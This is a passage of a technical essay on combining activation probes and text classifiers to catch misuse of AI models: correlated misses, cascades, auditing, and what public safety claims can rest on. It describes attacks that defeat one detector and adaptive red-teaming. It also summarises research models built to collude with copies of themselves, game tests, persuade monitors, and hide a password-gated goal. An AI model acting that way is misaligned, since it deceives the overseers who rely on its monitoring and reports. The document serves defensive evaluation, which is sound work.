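In the normal model, the benefit depends on the correlation r between the two detectors' scores within each class. The average scores for harmful and harmless cases are d standard deviations apart for each detector. Adding the two scores doubles that distance to 2d. The standard deviation of the sum is √(2 + 2r), so the new separation is

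2d / √(2 + 2r) = d × √(2 / (1 + r))

Dividing the sum by 2 to get an average doesn't change the result, because it shrinks the distance and the spread equally. *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments* (Tardiff, Kang and Gold, 2025) used the same relationship in an experiment on human judgment. People saw pairs of stars and decided whether they came from a source on the left or the right. When the two positions were more positively correlated, each pair gave less evidence, so the researchers moved the sources farther apart in proportion to √(1 + r) to keep the difficulty constant.

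The table applies the formula to two detectors, each with a separation of 5. Every rule has a total false-positive rate of 0.1%, so both thresholds are raised when either detector can flag a case and lowered when both must flag it. Each detector alone misses 2.8% of the cases it should flag.

| Correlation within each class | Separation of the average | Average misses | Either rule misses | Both rule misses |
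|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.27 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.77 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 7.07 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Even a correlation of 0.5 allows over 100 times as many misses as a correlation of 0. The either rule and the both rule perform almost equally well here. The either rule is known for catching more and the both rule for flagging less, but most of that difference disappears once the developer resets the thresholds to the same budget. The model assumes that the detectors' misses overlap as much as their false positives do. If they don't, the difference returns.

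The model also assumes that the detectors are equally good. If they aren't, a simple average is worse than the better detector alone when the weaker detector's separation is less than √(2 + 2r) − 1 times the stronger one's. If the stronger detector has a separation of 5, the average is worse when the weaker detector alone misses more than about 8% of harmful cases at a correlation of 0.8, or more than about 28% at a correlation of 0.5. Giving the weaker detector less weight reduces the problem, but the developer then has to choose the weights using cases outside the final test.

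### Why real misses may not follow the formula

The most doubtful assumption is that scores for harmful cases follow a single normal distribution. Misses come from the lower tail, and a small group of unusual attacks can make up most of that tail without changing the rest of the distribution much.

Suppose 99% of harmful cases fit the model with independent scores, but 1% use a new method that makes them look harmless to both detectors. Averaging the two scores will miss almost all of that 1%, so the overall miss rate will be about 1.0%. The correlation across all harmful cases will be only about 0.2. With that correlation and a separation of 5, the formula predicts a miss rate of about 0.04%, 25 times too low.

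False positives have the same problem. A threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate depends on the highest-scoring 0.1% of harmless conversations. If these are mostly technical questions about chemistry, and both detectors react to chemical terms, their scores will be more closely correlated on those conversations than in ordinary traffic. Developers should use the formula to understand why correlation matters, and measure the averaged score's actual miss rate on test cases.

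Averaging is also vulnerable when an attack completely defeats one detector. In the model with independent scores, suppose an attack gives harmful prompts the same probe scores as ordinary harmless ones but doesn't affect the text classifier. The either rule then misses 4.4% of these prompts, the average misses 33%, and the both rule misses 97%. If the attack lowers the probe's scores even further, the average misses more prompts, while the either rule's miss rate stays the same. Encoded text can cause the reverse problem, where a low score from a text classifier cancels a high score from the probe.

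A developer can limit this weakness by setting a minimum for each score before averaging, so that one very low score can't cancel strong evidence from the other detector. The developer can also flag any case where either score is extremely high, whatever the average. Both measures use some of the false-positive budget.

### What a cascade never checks

All the rules so far can require running the text classifier on every case. Böttcher and colleagues point out that testing in sequence gives the same verdicts as testing in parallel, with fewer tests. Under the "both" rule, the classifier needs to check only the cases the probe flags, while under the "either" rule it has to check every case the probe doesn't flag, which is nearly all traffic.

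Zhang and colleagues measured this difference with Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger open-weight model. The second pass alone took 95.8 milliseconds per request, while the sequential both rule averaged 19 to 23 milliseconds and the sequential either rule averaged 87 to 90. They also warn about an earlier implementation that sent only flagged requests to the second stage but counted results as if it used the either rule. Such a system would appear to combine the low latency of the both rule with the low miss rate of the either rule, which is impossible.

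A cascade usually works like the both rule with a very low threshold on the first stage. If u is the share of harmful cases that the first stage doesn't escalate, meaning send on to the second stage, then

miss rate = u + share of harmful cases that the first stage escalates and the second stage clears

In the worked example, the classifier alone misses 80 of the 1,000 harmful cases. Suppose the probe escalates 990 of the harmful cases, and the classifier would have caught 4 of the other 10. If the classifier makes the final decision on everything it receives, the cascade misses 84 cases, the original 80 plus those 4. Lowering the classifier's threshold can recover some of the 74 cases it received and cleared, but none of the 10 it never received, so even a perfect classifier would leave the cascade with a 1% miss rate.

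The first stage can use a low threshold because, as Anthropic explains, a false positive there leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the normal model with a separation of 5, a probe that escalates 5.5% of harmless cases fails to escalate only 0.03% of harmful ones. But if 1% of harmful cases are unusual attacks that look harmless to the probe, it will fail to escalate about 94.5% of them, and the cascade will miss about 1% of all harmful cases.

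Lowering the threshold also takes more compute, because more traffic goes to the second stage. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. A probe uses almost no compute, so with a probe as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total is about 0.055, about an eighth as much as the two-classifier cascade used.

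### Anthropic's production rule

The production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe checks every exchange while the model is responding, and the system escalates the exchange if the probe's score passes a threshold. During a month-long test on production traffic, it escalated about 5.5% of traffic. An exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores the escalated exchanges, and the system combines the two scores:

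final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

A logit is a detector's raw score before the sigmoid is applied. The system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, which is about one in every 110 escalated exchanges.

The four harmful exchanges below are invented. In these examples, the system escalates an exchange when the probe logit is above −1 and blocks it when the final score is above 2. Both thresholds are assumed, and the real ones are not public.

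| Exchange | Probe logit | Classifier logit | Escalated? | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | Yes | 3.55 | Blocked |
| B | 5 | −1 | Yes | 2.30 | Blocked |
| C | 0 | 4 | Yes | 1.80 | Missed |
| D | −3 | 9 | No | None | Missed |

In exchange B, the probe is confident enough to outweigh the classifier's mistake, which shows the benefit of including it in the final score. In exchange C, the probe's uncertainty outweighs a fairly high classifier score. For each point the probe logit drops, the classifier's score must rise by 1.22 points to keep the final score the same. Exchange D would have had a final score of 2.40, enough to block it, but the classifier never ran.

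In this system, the probe's score determines whether the classifier runs and then forms part of the final decision, so a low probe score can let an attack through at either point. The two detectors therefore don't have independent chances to catch an attack. For that, each would have to check every exchange and be able to block it alone.

Multiplying the two miss rates would badly underestimate how much is missed by a system in which the classifier checks only the exchanges the probe escalates. Suppose each detector alone misses 1.4% of harmful exchanges. If their misses were independent, multiplying would give a combined miss rate of 0.02%. But if the probe fails to escalate 0.5% of harmful exchanges, the system misses at least 0.5%, or 25 times as many, no matter how good the classifier is.

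Each detector's influence depends on how widely its logits vary as well as on its weight, so the probe doesn't necessarily have more influence because its weight is 0.55 and the classifier's is 0.45. If the classifier's logits ranged from −20 to 20 and the probe's from −3 to 3, the classifier would determine the outcome of most escalated cases, but it still couldn't affect any exchange that the probe hadn't escalated.

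This design improves on using the probe alone. The probe can escalate an exchange at a much lower threshold than it would need to refuse one, so the classifier can help catch attacks that a strict probe would miss. Anthropic measured the gains from combining the two detectors in ensembles that scored every exchange with both, so those gains don't account for attacks that the probe fails to escalate. Unlike the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, this system never lets the probe block an exchange before the classifier has scored it.

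### Auditing traffic that the probe clears

A developer can run the classifier on a random sample of the exchanges that the probe cleared, to see what the classifier would have caught. If 5.5% of traffic normally goes to the classifier, auditing 1% of the rest adds about 17% to the classifier's workload.

The audit sample must be large because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the probe fails to escalate 20 of those. A 1% audit of the 9.45 million exchanges the probe cleared would cover about 94,500 and probably include none of the 20. Finding no harmful exchanges in the audit would still be consistent with the probe having cleared up to 300, so the developer couldn't rule out that it was missing almost a quarter of all harmful exchanges.

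Repeating the audit every month gives a more precise estimate. If audits of 1% of cleared traffic find 5 harmful exchanges in total, the probe missed an estimated 500 over that period, with a 95% interval of roughly 160 to 1,170. The developer can also audit a larger share of exchanges that scored just below the escalation threshold, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The sample must still include some of the lowest-scoring exchanges, because an attack that completely fools the probe could be among them.

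Running known attacks through the system is much more efficient than the random audit, because every test case is harmful. If the probe failed to escalate 35 of 7,000 known attacks, the estimated loss would be 0.5%, with an interval of about 0.35% to 0.70%. This measures the loss only for the kinds of attack in the test, so the random audit is still needed.

An audit that relies on the text classifier to identify harmful exchanges will also miss some of them. In the worked example, such an audit would find only 60% of the harmful exchanges that the probe missed.

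A different combination of the same detectors could have caught those 3 cases. To find the other 2, people who can't see the scores need to review some of the exchanges that both detectors cleared. For known attacks, the developer already has the correct labels and only needs to record both scores to get a complete two-by-two table, including cases that the production system would never have sent to the classifier.

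### Choosing a rule

The best rule for combining the detectors depends on how much computation the developer can use, how many false positives are acceptable, and which mistakes both detectors make.

| Situation | Rule to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors can score everything, and they are about equally good | Average the scores | Attacks that completely fool one detector |
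| Some attacks are invisible to one detector but obvious to the other | Flag if either fires, with higher thresholds | The combined false-positive rate |
| The detectors wrongly flag different harmless cases but miss mostly the same harmful ones | Flag only if both fire, with lower thresholds | Attackers who need to fool only one detector |
| The text classifier costs too much to run on everything | Cascade with a low escalation threshold | Harmful cases that the probe never escalates |
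| One detector is much weaker, or its catches are nearly all cases the other also catches | Use the better detector alone | Whether a different second detector would add more |

Which rule is better can depend on how much worse a miss is than a false positive, especially when harmful requests are rare. In the worked example, the either rule's miss rate is 9 percentage points lower than the both rule's, but its false positive rate is 1.6 points higher. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, the either rule is better only if a miss is at least 1,800 times as bad as a false positive. A miss could easily be that bad when the request is for help with a biological weapon, but probably not when it is a mildly rude message. If 1 in 100 requests is harmful, a miss has to be only about 18 times as bad.

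A developer also has to measure overlap again whenever a rule changes the thresholds, because an overlap ratio measured for one rule can be badly wrong for another. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, the overlap ratio for misses is about 7 when each detector alone has a 0.1% false-positive rate. It is about 5 at the higher thresholds used when either detector can flag a case, and about 21 at the lower thresholds used when both must flag it.

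The safest way to choose a rule for combining the detectors is to save both detectors' scores for every test case and apply each rule to the same data. The developer should tune each rule to the same false-positive rate on one set of harmless cases, then compare misses on new attacks. Results for each type of attack matter more than a small difference in the overall average, because an attacker who finds a type that gets through can keep using it.

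## What the evidence allows a developer to claim about layered safeguards

Developers often describe a probe and a text classifier as layers of protection. This can mean at least four different things, and evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one.

### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The detectors rank cases differently | Both detectors' scores on the same harmful cases, and the same correlation for a comparable pair of text classifiers |
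| Together they miss fewer cases on a fixed test set | Miss rates for the pair and for the better detector alone, at the same false-positive rate, on cases that nobody used for tuning |
| Their joint misses are close to the number that independence predicts | A two-by-two table with enough joint misses to give a narrow interval for the overlap ratio |
| This remains true when attackers adapt | New attacks by people who get feedback from the combined system, with both detectors' scores for every success |

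The claim that two detectors rank attacks differently is the easiest to support and the least useful. A developer can then say that the detectors respond to partly different signals, which is a good reason to test them together. But they can rank the attacks they catch in different orders and still miss the same ones.

To claim that the pair misses fewer cases than the better single detector, the developer should run both on the same cases and count those that each catches and the other misses. Suppose the single detector misses 20 of 1,000 harmful cases and the pair, using the average of its two scores, misses 15. The pair catches 9 cases that the single detector misses, but misses 4 that the single detector catches. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this favorable to the pair about 13% of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck. With ten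 times as many cases and the same proportions, chance would very rarely produce such a split.

To claim near-independence, a developer has to define "near" in advance, and an overlap ratio between one half and two is one reasonable choice. Even if the measured ratio is exactly 1, its 95% interval fits inside those limits only when about 12 or more cases are missed by both detectors. Reaching that number would take about 3,000 harmful cases if the detectors miss 5% and 8% of them, and about 61,000 if each misses 1.4%.

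Most developers don't need the two safeguards' misses to be nearly independent. In the worked example with 1,000 harmful cases, the classifier caught 30 of the probe's 50 misses even though the overlap ratio was 5. Near-independence matters mainly to someone who wants to estimate the joint miss rate by multiplying the two miss rates, and a developer who has counted the joint misses has no reason to do that.

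Attackers can look for inputs that both detectors miss, so a low overlap in misses on fixed data doesn't guarantee that the combined system will stop them. To learn how it holds up against adaptive attackers, a developer needs testers who attack the combined system, learn which attempts it blocks, and try again. The overlap ratio is a poor summary of their results. If the system blocks an exchange whenever either detector flags it, every successful attack is one that both missed, however rarely they miss the same ordinary attacks. Reporting how much effort each success took, along with the testers' skill and access, is more informative. The developer also has to repeat the test after replacing the guarded model and its probe.

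### What developers have said in public

In its January 2026 announcement, Anthropic wrote that "the probe appears to see things the external classifier can't, and vice versa". Taken literally, this requires only that each detector catch some cases that the other misses, which is true of almost any two detectors, including the heavily overlapping ones in the worked example. How much protection each detector adds depends on how many such cases it catches.

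The study behind the announcement, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, supports the claim that probes and classifiers rank cases differently. It also gives fairly good evidence that using both reduces misses on a fixed test set. The correlations it reports between their scores don't establish that the two are nearly independent.

Anthropic also describes probes as "harder to fool", because an attacker can manipulate the model's final output more easily than its internal representations. This claim about adaptive attackers is plausible for ordinary customers, who can't inspect Claude's activations. It is less plausible for someone with full access to a model, since Liu and colleagues' automated attacker always got past a single-layer probe. Anthropic's red-teaming found too few vulnerabilities to show how much the probe contributed.

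Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It gives more detail about a deployed system, which Anthropic uses to block harmful cyber use of Fable. A probe screens all traffic, and when it flags something as related to cybersecurity, a language model trained as a classifier reviews it too. The two verdicts together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

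This probe seems to detect mainly whether a conversation is about hacking, while the classifier judges whether it is harmful. Recognizing the topic is easier, so the probe may escalate nearly all undisguised attacks. But it will also escalate a lot of legitimate security work, leaving the classifier to make most of the difficult judgments. Calling the two detectors separate layers would then overstate the protection, because for many attacks only the classifier is judging harm.

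Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful cyber requests, meaning they flag essentially all of them. This shows that the system as a whole works on familiar examples, but it leaves too few misses to measure whether the two detectors miss the same cases.

In another test, on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic had a language model grade conversations drawn from its monitoring probes. If those probes resemble the one that screens traffic for blocking, the test will leave out many of the requests that the screening probe misses. The results are still useful for comparing how often different Claude models block legitimate work, which was one of Anthropic's aims.

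Anthropic also tests its safeguards against an attacker that adapts. In an evaluation called rewind-attacker, a language model trained only to be helpful acts as a human red-teamer. It can call the guarded model up to 400 times, is told when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. An automated check confirms whether the attacker achieved a specific harmful goal. This is the right kind of test for a claim about adaptive attackers. To learn what each layer contributes, Anthropic could repeat the evaluation with only the probe or only the classifier active, and record both detectors' scores for each successful attack.

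Anthropic says its wider testing found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective on many tasks with a highly capable model. Less severe jailbreaks could still exist, and Anthropic says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. The claim that no critical jailbreak was found is about the whole system's resistance to attack, so it doesn't depend on the safeguards missing cases independently and isn't evidence that they do.

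The cascade result from Kramár and colleagues at Google comes closest to supporting the claim of fewer misses on a fixed test set, although their error measure also counts false positives. They explicitly do not claim significant protection against adaptive attacks.

According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 systems use a fast classifier to recognize high-risk topics such as biology and send only that material to a check that uses more compute. This is a cascade, but their description doesn't mention activations, so it isn't evidence for any of the four claims about probes. None of the three companies' results described here is a joint miss rate.

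### What Anthropic's release pause shows

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, it called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

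These two statements are compatible because the acceptable miss rate depends on what the guarded model can do. If a successful attack on a new model could cause ten times as much harm, the developer would have to cut successful attacks to a tenth to keep expected harm the same. A 0.5% miss rate that was tolerable for the old model would have to fall to 0.05%.

The pause shows that Anthropic isn't confident enough in its current misuse classifiers to rely on them for more capable models, but it doesn't show that they fail on the models already in use. The standard Amodei mentions could concern misses, false positives or both, and "classifiers" may include probes, since Anthropic sometimes uses the word for them too. The announcement is therefore no evidence about which type of detector is weaker or how much the two types' misses overlap. It is a good reason for developers to specify the model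 and date in any claim about safeguards.

### Does interpretability add an independent layer?

Probes are a simple tool from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Researchers disagree about how much protection interpretability can add to methods that only read text. Amodei made an ambitious case for it in an earlier essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that developers can put filters on a model, but there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and they can only be found by experiment. He suggested that looking inside models might let developers block all of them systematically.

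FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, made a more specific argument about lies. The team, at an AI safety research organization, trained three models to show how monitors that only read text can fail:

- One model judged the safety of other models' responses accurately, but always approved transcripts in which a copy of itself helped with biological weapons.
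- Another wrote code that worked only for the one test case it had been given, then persuaded a weaker monitor to accept it, even though the researchers had warned the monitor about this trick.
- A third had a hidden goal of using the word "incidentally" in answers about physics, and denied it unless the user gave a password.

A linear probe can't collude with another model or fall for a clever argument, because it only calculates a weighted sum. It may also detect a hidden goal that never appears in the text. Collusion is especially relevant to developers who use a copy of the guarded model as a text monitor. This setup often recovers much of a probe's performance, but it is risky if the model might be untrustworthy.

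The researchers built these failures deliberately, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. To argue for layering, a developer would also need to run a probe on the same three models and count how many of the text monitor's misses it catches.

FAR.AI's team acknowledges that probes have weaknesses of their own. A linear probe can use only information that the model represents in a simple enough form, and it may learn the wrong signal from its training data. Text monitors may perform better on unfamiliar cases because they start from language models with broad knowledge of the world, whereas a probe starts from random weights. The team's answer is to train on larger and more varied data and to keep using text monitors.

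Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, is less optimistic about what either approach can achieve. He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI could fake its words much more easily than its internal processes. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that he was holding text-based methods to a stricter standard than he applied to interpretability. Interpretability tools also make errors, and it is very hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive mechanism that researchers have missed.

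Nanda suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might need about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect either approach to reach that against an AI far more intelligent than people without a major breakthrough. He still wants interpretability in a portfolio of imperfect methods, partly because it can add "de-correlated signal". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, he called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. His argument is a good reason to try a probe alongside a text classifier, but he only expects the low correlation, so a developer would still have to measure it.

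One reader replied to Nanda that text-based methods may look better in research than they will in practice. The reader argued that companies train commercial models heavily to sound friendly, which could make a model's words less trustworthy than its activations. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had tried to suggest text-based methods that could work despite this training.

Dung and Mai argue that shared failures are a concern. They judged whether each of seven methods for making AI systems safe would be vulnerable to seven general conditions. The table gives their judgments for two of the methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them to influence the model's behavior.

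| Condition | RLHF | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to accept costs for safety | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| The model becomes deceptive early in development | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| AI systems collude with each other | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehavior | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
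| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Training for good behavior has dangerous effects in new situations | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

Adding representation engineering to RLHF covers three of RLHF's five weaknesses. The other two are also the two weaknesses of representation engineering, so adding RLHF does not cover them.

Dung and Mai's table is weak evidence about whether probes and text classifiers miss the same cases. They assessed methods for training safe models and deliberately left out monitoring, which they consider promising because it is so different from those methods. The table's entries are theoretical judgments without failure rates, and two methods vulnerable to the same condition may still fail on different cases. Dung and Mai also conclude that interpretability-based methods are an important part of defense in depth, because representation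 engineering has different weaknesses from the other methods. Their warning about shared failures is therefore compatible with Nanda's case for a portfolio.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether training could teach a model to hide information from a probe. Dung and Mai worry that representation engineering, especially when combined with training, may make a model better at deceiving. FAR.AI's team thinks ordinary reinforcement learning is less likely to hide information from probes than from text monitors, because the model needs its internal representations to do its work and because this training puts more pressure on outputs than on activations. They report finding surprisingly little optimization against probes in their own experiments. That is encouraging for probes that only monitor a finished model, but less so if a developer also rewards the model for getting a good score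 from the probe. A developer who presents a probe as a separate layer should therefore disclose whether the probe's scores influenced the model's training.

Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "independent". A probe is independent of a text classifier in that it works differently and can use information that isn't in the text. There is good evidence for this, particularly from lies that look the same as honest answers. A developer can reasonably call a probe a useful additional layer, but this evidence doesn't justify claiming that its misses are statistically independent of the classifier's.

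### A claim that others can check

To make a useful public claim, a developer has to report the test data, the thresholds, the number of joint misses and their confidence interval, and the kind of attacker the claim covers. The developer should also describe how the system combines the detectors and give the system's miss rate, which in a cascade can be higher than the joint miss rate.

Publishing total counts probably wouldn't help attackers much, but a detailed breakdown could point them to weaknesses that both detectors share. Outside evaluators could check the breakdown privately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legally requiring frontier AI companies to have evaluators with employee-like access, and Johnson reports that Anthropic has already given such access to METR, SecureBio and Accenture. With that access, evaluators could read the cases both detectors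 missed, check the labels and confirm that nobody tuned the detectors on the test cases.

The invented statement below uses the counts from the worked example. It says that the pair misses fewer cases on a fixed test set and that the misses are not independent. It does not guarantee any level of performance against adaptive attackers.

> In October 2026, the company tested the probe and the exchange classifier that protect its current model on 1,000 harmful exchanges about chemical weapons. Outside experts produced each exchange with a different attack while both detectors were switched off, and reviewers who could not see the detectors' scores confirmed that every exchange was harmful. The company used none of these exchanges for training or tuning, and it did not use the probe's scores to train the model. It set both detectors' thresholds in advance. On 10,000 separate harmless exchanges,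 half of them about chemistry, each detector flagged 1%, and the system, which blocks an exchange when either detector flags it, blocked 1.8%. The probe missed 50 of the harmful exchanges, the classifier missed 80, and both missed 20, or 2.0% (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 3.1%). Independent misses would have produced a joint rate of 0.4%, so the company does not claim that the detectors fail independently. When each detector was used alone, with its threshold adjusted to give the same 1.8% false-positive rate, the probe missed 38 exchanges and the classifier missed 61. These results apply to attacks like those in the test, by people who have had no feedback from the detectors, and not to attackers who can test the system repeatedly and adapt. The company will repeat the test whenever it changes the model, either detector or a threshold.
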